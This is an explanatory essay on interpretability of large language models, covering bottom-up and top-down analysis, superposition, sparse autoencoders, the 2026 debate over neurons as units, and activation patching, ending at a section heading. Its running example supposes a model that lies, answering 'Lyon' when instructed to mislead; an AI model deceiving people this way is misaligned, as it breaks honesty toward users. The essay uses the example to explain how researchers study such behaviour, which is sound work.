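# Top-Down and Bottom-Up Approaches to Understanding Large Neural Networks, and the Comparative Anatomy of Model Families

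## What it means to study a network from the bottom up or the top down

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted by a training process rather than rules written by people. The best-known examples are large language models, which produce text by predicting one small piece after another. Developers design the training, but they almost never know what mechanisms the finished network uses, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Interpretability researchers study the inside of the network to find those mechanisms.

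Researchers working from the bottom up start with small parts of a network, work out what each one does, and then study how they combine to produce behaviour. Those working from the top down start with a behaviour or a concept, such as lying, and look for the large-scale pattern of internal activity that corresponds to it. Researchers can also use either approach to compare networks and see whether the same structures appear in models of different sizes, from different developers, or with different training data.

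### The parts of a transformer

The smallest part of a network is the neuron, a unit that outputs a single number for each input. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. A layer is a set of neurons that operate in parallel.

Training sets a network's weights, which then stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, so they change with every word. A researcher who studies the weights is studying what the network would do with any input, while one who records activations learns what it did with the inputs they tried.

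Language models mostly share a design called the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running version of this vector the residual stream. The stream passes through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is where the neurons sit. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. So at any depth the stream is a plain sum:

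stream after block *n* = original token vector + everything that the layers up to block *n* have added

After the last block, a final step converts the residual stream into a score for every possible next token. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) still builds on this description and treats the stream as the only channel through which a transformer's components pass information across layers and positions.

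Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel to move information between tokens. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of "bank", which could mean a financial institution until a head brings in information from "mud" and "fish" earlier in the text. Elhage and colleagues show that a head does this through two separable computations, one that determines how much to take from each earlier token and another that determines what to copy from those tokens' streams and in what form to write it into the current one.

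GPT-3, the 2020 language model that Elhage and colleagues use for comparison, has 96 layers. They say the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They also point out that rotating the whole stream, and adjusting the weights around it to match, would not change anything the model does. There is therefore no special reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything, which is partly why researchers look at directions.

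A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes features as directions, meaning fixed linear combinations of the neurons in a layer. For a given input, the activations of a layer's *n* neurons are the coordinates of a point in *n*-dimensional space, and a feature's strength is how far that point lies along the feature's direction. For example, if a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 4, and the feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8), its strength is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

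Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a "furriness" direction. Different cats all land far along it, and far along others such as "pointy-earedness". They caution that how far an input lands along a direction doesn't mean the same thing for every feature. For loudness, a higher score may well mean a louder thing. But nothing is more or less the Golden Gate Bridge, so a score for that feature is better understood as how strongly the input evokes the bridge. The idea that networks encode features as directions is still a hypothesis, though a good deal of evidence supports it. It allows for superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has neurons because their directions overlap.

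### Two distinctions in one pair of words

Researchers define "bottom-up" and "top-down" differently. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them by the unit of analysis. Its top-down programme focuses on representations (patterns of activity across many neurons) rather than individual neurons or circuits (sets of connected parts that carry out a computation together). *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them by the starting point. Top-down work maps predefined concepts to parts of the model, while bottom-up work starts without a theory of what it will find. Sharkey and colleagues also go by the starting point and don't mention size. Their distinction is whether researchers start with components and look for their roles, or start with roles and look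 for the components that fill them.

These are separate distinctions, and all four combinations are possible. Take a model that lies. Suppose it normally answers that Paris is the capital of France, but says Lyon when its instructions give it a reason to mislead. (If it simply had the fact wrong, that would be an error and not a lie.) What a researcher examines first depends on both choices:

| | With a hypothesis about lying | Without a hypothesis |
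|---|---|---|
| **Small units** | Test whether particular neurons or attention heads behave differently when the model lies | Catalogue neurons or features one by one, and see later whether any bear on lying |
| **Large units** | Compare activity across a whole layer in honest and dishonest answers, and look for a direction that separates them | Sort activity or weights into broad patterns, then ask what each pattern is for |

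The usual top-down study belongs at the bottom left and the classic bottom-up study at the top right, which is presumably why people conflate the two distinctions. Studies can also fall in the other two cells. Network Dissection, which Davies and Khakzar describe in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), checks single neurons in image models against visual concepts that people have labelled in advance, so it combines small units with a hypothesis. And a bottom-up researcher who wants to explain the answer "Lyon" has already chosen a behaviour, and would begin with the parts that raised the score of "Lyon" on this prompt and trace backwards.

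Vilas and colleagues warn against equating levels of abstraction with physical scale. A feature, for example, may spread over every neuron in a layer and still be one small item in an account of the network. So once bottom-up researchers adopt features as their parts, they are studying directions in activation space, as top-down researchers do. But they also want to know how one direction gives rise to another, while top-down researchers can leave that question open.

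Starting without a hypothesis can help because a network may not use the concepts a person would think to look for. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the kind of arithmetic one does on a clock face. The network used a method built from Fourier transforms, where a person might use simple carries, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect. Olah and colleagues had a milder surprise when they found neurons in an image network that detect fine patterns on one side and coarse patterns on the other. These neurons seem to help find the edges of objects against a blurred background.

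Even a bottom-up researcher has to choose which component to examine, what to perturb and which behaviours to count as a response. Vilas and colleagues argue that these choices carry assumptions, which do more damage when they go unexamined. This seems right, and it makes the second distinction a matter of degree. They also note that some top-down findings have misled people, because a different mechanism could have produced the same observations. In the lying example, a direction that separates honest from dishonest answers might track the intention to deceive, the falsity of the sentence, or just the presence of an instruction to mislead.

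A study described as "mechanistic interpretability" may be bottom-up or top-down, because researchers define the term differently. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, reserve it for bottom-up work and contrast it with top-down, "concept-based" interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues apply it to both. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, coined the term for the reverse engineering of networks, but *Mechanistic?* (2024) finds that many recent works use it for any inspection of a model's internals.

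### Marr's levels and two views of the brain

Neuroscientists had these arguments first, and interpretability researchers have borrowed two of their frameworks. The older one comes from David Marr, who held that one can analyse an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what the system does and why. The algorithmic (or representational) level covers how it encodes information and the steps it takes from input to output. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give the example of a cash register. At the computational level, it adds. At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal digits from right to left, carrying whenever a column exceeds nine, or it might use binary. At the implementation level, either algorithm could run on gears or silicon.

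He and colleagues then apply the levels to a deceptive model. At the computational level, they would ask what function the deception serves in the model's wider behaviour and what formally counts as lying for such a system. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the model represents the true state of the world and the intention to deceive, and how it combines them to produce an answer. At the implementation level, they would ask which layers, heads or neurons do this, and whether these are clustered or spread through the network. They judged that most interpretability research had studied implementation and some had studied algorithms, while the computational level remained underexplored. That gap matters because a search for the mechanism of lying can go wrong from the start if nobody has defined what counts as a lie.

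Davies and Khakzar add that a useful algorithmic account of a trained network, in Marr's sense, must say what the activation vectors stand for and what the operations on them accomplish. The vectors are the representations and running the network is the algorithm, but saying only this explains nothing.

It is tempting to match top-down analysis with Marr's upper levels and bottom-up analysis with the lowest. Zou and colleagues do not do this. They give each approach an algorithmic and an implementational side, following a contrast that the neuroscientists David Barack and John Krakauer drew in 2021:

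- On the **Sherringtonian view**, cognition comes from signals passing between nodes over specific connections, and neurons wired into circuits implement it. The name refers to Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes in this way.
- On the **Hopfieldian view**, cognition consists of movement within, or transformations between, representational spaces, and the joint activity of whole populations of neurons implements those spaces. The name refers to John Hopfield, though the view is distinct from the "Hopfield networks" that also bear his name.

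A standard experiment shows the difference. A monkey watches a field of moving dots and indicates with its eyes which way most of them are going. A Sherringtonian explanation follows the signal from cells that respond to motion in a particular direction to other cells that add up the evidence until it reaches a threshold. A Hopfieldian explanation treats all those cells as one population and plots its state as a point in a space, with one axis for the strength of the motion and another for the choice. The decision is a path through that space. Hopfieldians accept that neurons and wiring matter, but they explain cognition first in terms of the space and use the wiring to explain how the space comes about.

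Zou and colleagues liken bottom-up interpretability to Sherrington's view of the brain and their own programme to Hopfield's. They hold that the Sherringtonian view has explained simple mechanisms well but has had difficulty explaining complex ones, and they expect something similar in AI. The parallel may not prove much. Neuroscientists have not settled the matter, and a 2023 CCN conference session, *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, included both Barack and Krakauer as speakers. Researchers can also have every weight in a network, which no neuroscientist has for a monkey, so a strategy that stalled in neuroscience for lack of data need not stall in AI.

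### Comparative anatomy and universality

The idea of comparing networks with each other also came from biology. Olah's rough note *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (October 2021) likens people who look inside neural networks to early anatomists performing the first dissections. It describes anatomy at several scales. The later layers of some networks have very distinctive patterns of weights, which Olah compared to tissues, and he imagined a kind of histology that would study networks by those patterns. He compared components that specialise in particular tasks to brain regions or, more loosely, organs, and he compared features and circuits to tiny veins. He wrote that looking at several networks is somewhat like taxonomy and comparative anatomy, and that following one network through its training is like developmental anatomy.

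Olah is a founder of the bottom-up school, but he saw no conflict in also studying large units such as "tissues" and "regions". In an interview the same year, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he described small circuits as a foundation for understanding larger structures, and said that these larger structures might help answer questions about safety.

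Olah called the analogies in his note speculative and non-rigorous, said they leaned towards his own work, described himself as a lay person in biology, and allowed that he might not stand by the text if he thought about it more. One obvious weakness of the comparison is that animals often resemble each other because they share an ancestor, whereas two networks trained from separate random weights have no common ancestor. Olah therefore preferred to compare them to convergent evolution, as when bats and dolphins independently developed echolocation. He conceded that even this fits loosely, because echolocation is a capability and he was interested in internal similarities. He thought a closer match would be two organisms arriving at the same chemical or, for circuits, the same mutation arising several times.

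Comparative anatomy of this sort depends on the universality hypothesis. Olah and colleagues stated it in 2020 as the third of three claims about neural networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called all three speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann's first two claims survive in modern biology, but the third turned out to be badly wrong.

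The weaker part of the hypothesis is that features are universal, and the stronger part is that circuits are too. Two networks might learn the same features but compute them in different ways, in which case only the weaker part would be true. Similar behaviour by itself is no evidence for either part, since, as Vilas and colleagues point out, different algorithms can produce the same capacity. Two models could tell the same lie about Lyon through quite different internal computations. The word "analogous" also leaves open how close a match has to be, and universality would be false under a strict enough standard and trivial under a loose enough one. If universality holds for the features involved in lying, researchers who find them in one model will know roughly what to look for in the next. If it fails, they will have to start again with each new model.

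## Choosing the unit: single neurons or learned features

Bottom-up researchers have to choose a smallest part before they can trace how the parts connect. They have mostly chosen between neurons, which are already part of the model, and learned features, which are directions that researchers usually train a second network to find. Researchers began with neurons in image models and largely switched to learned features when they moved to language models. In 2026 several groups argued that the switch was a mistake, or at least premature.

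### The neuron for cats and cars

Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours looking at individual neurons in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and concluded that the typical neuron was understandable. One of their best examples was a family of neurons that detect curves, each at its own angle. The images they generated to make one of these neurons fire as strongly as possible showed curves, and the photographs that made it fire most contained curves at the expected angle. As they rotated those photographs, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle started. They could also see from the weights that each detector responds to simpler curve detectors firing at every point along its arc. When they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own explanation, it behaved much like the original.

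Other neurons respond to several unrelated things, and Olah and colleagues called these polysemantic. Neuron 4e:55, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They insisted that it was not detecting some subtle property shared by cats and cars, because the images they generated to excite it contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

A large number of polysemantic neurons would make the bottom-up plan unworkable, though a handful would not. The explainer *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of two connected neurons that each carry five features. The single weight between them governs 25 possible connections between features, and it is very hard to tell which of these the network is using.

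To explain such neurons, Olah and colleagues proposed superposition, in which a circuit spreads a feature across many neurons, presumably to fit more features into a limited number of neurons. In their example, a car feature seemed to spread into neurons that otherwise detected dogs. They hoped somebody would find a way to "unfold" such a network into one with pure features.

Polysemanticity and superposition are different, though people often treat them as the same thing, and much of the later argument depends on the distinction. Polysemanticity is the observation that a single neuron responds to several features. Superposition is one explanation for it, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes others. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features, along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic.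 But there is no superposition, because the layer has no more features than neurons and the two directions are at right angles, so neither feature interferes with the other.

### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition proper needs more features than dimensions. The smallest example has three features in a plane, with their directions spaced evenly at 120 degrees:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

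When several features are present, the layer holds the sum of their directions. The reading for each feature is its strength, measured by how far that sum extends along the feature's direction. When only one feature is present, its reading should be 1 and the others should be 0. But f₁ · f₂ = 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, so feature 2 reads −0.5 when only feature 1 is present. The other pairs give the same unwanted reading, which is the interference.

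| Features present | What the layer holds | Reading for f₁ | Reading for f₂ | Reading for f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| f₁ and f₂ | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the next layer turns negative readings into zero, as many neurons do, the first row comes out perfectly. In the second row the right two features come out at half strength, and in the third everything is lost. So the arrangement works only if features seldom occur together. If each of the three features occurs independently on 1% of inputs, about 1% of the inputs with any feature have two or more. If each occurs on half of inputs, that share is more than half.

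High-dimensional spaces have room for far more directions nearly at right angles to each other than they have dimensions. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a toy network that Anthropic trained to remember 400 features with 30 neurons.

Rotating the whole triangle would change what each of the two neurons responds to but leave all the readings in the table unchanged. Under superposition, then, the particular mix of features that excites a neuron is nearly arbitrary. Two networks could store the same three features and have no neuron in common, which would make it hard to compare models neuron by neuron.

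### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If a layer does store features this way, researchers have to recover the directions without knowing in advance what they are. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Training one goes like this:

1. Run the language model over a large body of text and record the activation vector **x** at one chosen place, for a great many tokens.
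2. Encode. Multiply **x** by a matrix, add a bias, and set negative results to zero: **z** = ReLU(W₁**x** + **b**₁). The vector **z** has one number for each dictionary entry, and there are usually many times more entries than **x** has dimensions.
3. Decode. Rebuild the activations from those numbers: **x̂** = W₂**z** + **b**₂. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, and **z** gives the amount of each to add.
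4. Compute the loss, L = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ zᵢ, and adjust both matrices and both biases to reduce it. The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilt the activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes every active feature cost something, and λ sets the price.

Training also keeps the columns of W₂ at a fixed length. Otherwise, it could make the penalty negligible by shrinking the numbers in **z** and lengthening the columns to compensate.

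Suppose the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ are the triangle's three directions, the biases are zero, and the input is (1, 0). The encoder produces (1, −0.5, −0.5), the ReLU turns this into (1, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (1, 0) exactly. One active feature accounts for the input, which would be spread across both neurons if the triangle were rotated slightly.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of features. For a single feature with true strength 1 and estimated strength z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the estimate is 0.9. Many researchers therefore replace the penalty with a top-k rule. The encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and the SAE is trained on reconstruction error alone. This removes the bias towards smaller values, but researchers have to choose k, and a plain top-k SAE uses the same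 number of features for every token, whether it is a full stop or a word in a legal argument.

The features in a finished dictionary have no labels. To label them, researchers collect the passages on which a feature fires most strongly, show a language model the tokens and how strongly the feature fires on each, and ask what the passages have in common. They can then test the label by having a model predict from the label alone where the feature will fire. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, lists a feature from an SAE with about 131,000 entries, trained on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini labelled it as instances of the phrase "clean up" and its variations. The feature's page draws on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens.

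An SAE only approximates the network it describes, and the error can be large. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a model performs when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations at one layer. With the best SAEs of the time, the model usually predicted text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The SAEs evidently left out information the model uses to predict text. Researchers who study an SAE's features may therefore learn more about the SAE than about the network.

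### The case for going back to neurons

Some researchers kept studying individual neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported clear examples in language models of both neurons with one meaning and superposition. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly on neurons. Opinion remained unsettled, though. In the same month, Liu, Miao and colleagues still treated polysemanticity as widespread in *NeuronScope*, and proposed a system of several AI agents to handle it.

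Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire who co-wrote *Zoom In*, went much further in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and others misread the main examples of superposition, including evidence he had helped produce, and that researchers can mostly study a network's own neurons without untangling anything first. He calls this a working hypothesis.

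He argues that if the network had stored the car in a combination of dog neurons, some later neuron would have to read that combination to get the car back. He reports that no later neuron does, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. He kept the size and training data the same and changed only the architecture, adding improvements other researchers had since made to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, he judged 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If unrelated things share a neuron because the network has too few neurons to separate them, this should happen most in the small versions. Instead, he found that the small versions'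 neurons covered coarser categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several for particular kinds.

This is probably the best evidence in the essay, because superposition and his own account predict different results and he tested them by varying the size. However, it covers only one type of image network, and he judged the results himself. It also doesn't settle what the original cat-and-car neuron was doing. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape shared by cats and cars. He and his co-authors ruled out that kind of shared property in 2020. He may well be right this time, but the reversal shows how much the interpretation of a neuron depends on what the observer counts as one thing.

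He attributes most of the neurons that still look polysemantic to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it detected unrelated things, though each step was small. This kind of explanation is risky because people can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. Watching the neuron during training guards against this, because it shows whether the intermediate steps appear in the right order.

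### What counts as one job

Cammarata's headline estimate is about language models, and he counts "poles" rather than neurons. The MLP neurons in many recent language models multiply two numbers:

activation = SiLU(**g** · **x**) × (**u** · **x**)

Here **x** is the input from the residual stream, and **g** and **u** are two sets of weights belonging to the neuron. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. The second factor can have either sign, so the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron then adds its activation times one fixed vector **w** to the stream, so an activation of −3 subtracts 3**w**. The two signs are the neuron's two poles, and quite different text can produce each one.

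From preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Earlier figures were much lower. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The same year, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. The models, tools and standards all changed in between, so these figures don't form a single trend.

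The 90% figure depends heavily on the threshold for "one job", as Cammarata says. It depends partly on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron's strongest activations are about Donald Trump, while its weaker ones include MAGA hats and people around him. A neuron for the Titanic fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. The figure also depends on how closely related two things must be to count as one, such as similar idioms in two languages. When he looked more closely at some small samples and considered only strong activations, about 97% were something other than arbitrary mixtures. That is a looser test than having one job, so the two percentages are not comparable.

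Faulty tools can also push the figure down. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions until Cammarata noticed that in many of those cases the next word was "boat", which the tool had missed because it checked only earlier words. Counting each pole separately pushes the figure up. A neuron that responded to tax law when positive and to birdsong when negative would count as two clean poles, but in the older studies it would have counted as one polysemantic neuron. Counting this way is defensible because the two signs have opposite effects on the model, but it makes the comparison with 2023 even looser. Cammarata gives little weight to the single score and says he kept it because early reviewers felt unanchored without one.

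### Goodfire's measurements

On 10 November, the company published a technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many separate blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. It tested three ways in which neurons might be unworkable as a unit.

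The first possibility was that a neuron's influence is spread across all its activations, weak and strong. For each token they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, and the model's loss (its average error in predicting text) rose by only 2.9%. This result doesn't depend on how a neuron's job is defined. It supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on strong activations, since those affect the output most.

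Next they asked how many roles a neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons drove each firing and which later parts used the result, then grouped firings with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Like the 90% figure, their count of modes depends on how alike two firings must be to go in the same group, although grouping by connections is less subjective than deciding whether two texts are about the same thing.

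Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each. A second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is easy, because even a description as vague as "American places" would probably separate passages about Colorado from random ones. A harder test would use passages about Utah as the alternative. Another test removed a neuron and substituted activations that a model had guessed from the description, token by token. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could have repaired. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a sample of 10 billion tokens. These results don't depend on how many things a neuron responds to, since a description with two parts could pass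 all of the tests.

An outside group has since repeated the first test on other models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9%, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still went up:

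| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These shares are well above the 7.8% that Goodfire kept, partly because Goodfire exempted the "shared expert", a block that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert's neurons, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, though ranking all of them together lowered the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorted the tokens before they reached the neurons. The group has not checked this in Goodfire's model and suspects that that model's router behaves differently. It plans a separate study of the 90% claim.

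So sparsity seems real but milder in ordinary dense models, and a low percentage can still mean a quarter of a million neurons for one token. The choice of test prompts also matters because, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a main purpose of this research was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. The rise averaged 2.9% over ordinary text, but it could be much larger on the unusual prompts that safety researchers care about most.

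### Judging a neuron by what it writes

All these studies start wholly or partly from what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study by two Anthropic researchers, puts more weight on what the neuron adds to the model when it fires. It uses the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*), to translate the vector each neuron adds to the residual stream into words.

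Their example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs are as polysemantic as those of the neuron for cats and cars, but it has a single effect on the output, adding "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. The neuron produces this effect when its activation is negative, which subtracts its vector instead of adding it.

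Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result answers a narrower question than Cammarata's 90%, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The John neuron, for example, passes Shone and Dunlap's test even though its inputs are unrelated. Their figure also depends on the threshold for calling two concepts unrelated and on whether what the neuron adds can be named using the J-lens.

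They also tested two other objections to using neurons as the unit. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so the spread is a much smaller problem than it would be if the neurons were unreadable.

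In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons, which need no training or labels, generally did better than keyword or similarity search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### The objections

Cammarata's essay drew criticism within days, before either of the November studies appeared. According to the summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Potts also criticizes SAEs. His blog post *Methodological disaster zone* mocks them, partly because he considers training them more art than science. The companion paper partly answers the charge that the essay was a hunch, at least for one model. His point about the underlying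 problems still stands, because knowing what each neuron does is only a start on explaining how thousands of them produce an answer.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. This is compatible with most of Cammarata's findings, because researchers could know what every unit in a model represents and still not understand what the units compute together.

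Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) also reported his view that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. The threshold matters here too, because a neuron can be called readable when its strong activations have a sensible label, even if its weak ones remain obscure. In a conciliatory reply, Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far, that the work was not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

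Even if he is right about neurons, superposition may occur elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, at least for well-trained models near full capacity. The stream needs compression more because it is typically several times narrower than the MLP layers that write to it. Superposition everywhere would also produce too much noise from interference. She also cites results from a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components, which yielded fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. If the neurons represented extra features in superposition, one would expect more.

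On this view, the right unit depends on which part of the model is being studied. The residual stream has no neurons of its own and no natural coordinates, so researchers still need a set of directions to interpret it. They can train an SAE to find them or, if Shone and Dunlap are right that a neuron's output means much the same thing in most layers, they can try the vectors that the model's own neurons write to the stream.

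## Tracing circuits from parts to behaviour

Once researchers have chosen a unit of analysis, they then work out which units produce a given behaviour and how information passes between them. They treat the network as a graph, with the units as nodes and the connections as edges. A circuit is a small part of this graph, and its nodes can be neurons, learned features, or larger parts such as attention heads and MLP layers.

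### Activation patching

Researchers often find out which nodes matter by using activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. The two runs need prompts that differ in one detail, such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas".

1. **Clean run.** Run the model on the Dallas prompt and store its activations. It answers "Austin".
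2. **Corrupted run.** Run the model on the Oakland prompt. It answers "Sacramento".
3. **Patch.** Run the Oakland prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one head at the last token, with the stored value from the Dallas run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
4. **Measure.** See how far the answer has moved from "Sacramento" towards "Austin".

Suppose the score for "Austin" minus the score for "Sacramento" is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after the patch. Then:

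share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0.5 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.5

Patching in this head's output alone restores half the difference. The researcher repeats the patch for every head and MLP layer and keeps those with large effects.

Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse, copying a corrupted activation into the clean run. The two versions can give different results. If two heads each supply the information that the state is Texas, corrupting one may change nothing because the other still works, while restoring either may be enough to bring back "Austin".

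A patch like this measures a node's total effect, including its effect through later nodes. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) explains how to test a single edge of the graph by isolating the node's direct effect on one later node. The later node's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so researchers can subtract the first node's old output from that sum and add the new one, without editing any other node's input.

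Patching can miss important nodes because later parts of the model sometimes compensate for the change. It also detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts above ask for a capital, so the parts that respond to this request have much the same activations in both runs, and patching will miss them.

### The induction head

One of the best-understood circuits in language models continues a repeated pattern. After "A B … A", it predicts "B". Elhage and colleagues described it in 2021 in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model should continue with "Sally".

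The circuit needs two heads in different layers:

- The **previous-token head** comes first. At each position it attends to the token just before and copies that token's identity into the current position's residual stream. The stream at "Sally" now contains two pieces of information, that this token is "Sally" and that the one before it was "Aunt".
- The **induction head** is in a later layer. At the second "Aunt", it compares the current token with the "token before" information stored at each earlier position. The best match is at "Sally", so the head attends there and copies "Sally" to the end of the text, which raises its score as the next word.

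The later head has to attend to "Sally", one position after the first "Aunt", and it can do that only because the earlier head has marked "Sally" as coming after "Aunt". A single head matching tokens directly would match the second "Aunt" with the first and copy "Aunt" again. The mechanism does not depend on what the words mean, so it works for names that did not appear in training.

Patching can test the explanation. A researcher replaces the first "Aunt" with "Uncle" to make the corrupted prompt, then copies the previous-token head's output at "Sally" from the corrupted run into the clean one. The induction head should then attend less to "Sally", and the score for "Sally" should fall. Copying the previous-token head's output at an unrelated word, such as "loved", should make almost no difference.

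### From Dallas through Texas to Austin

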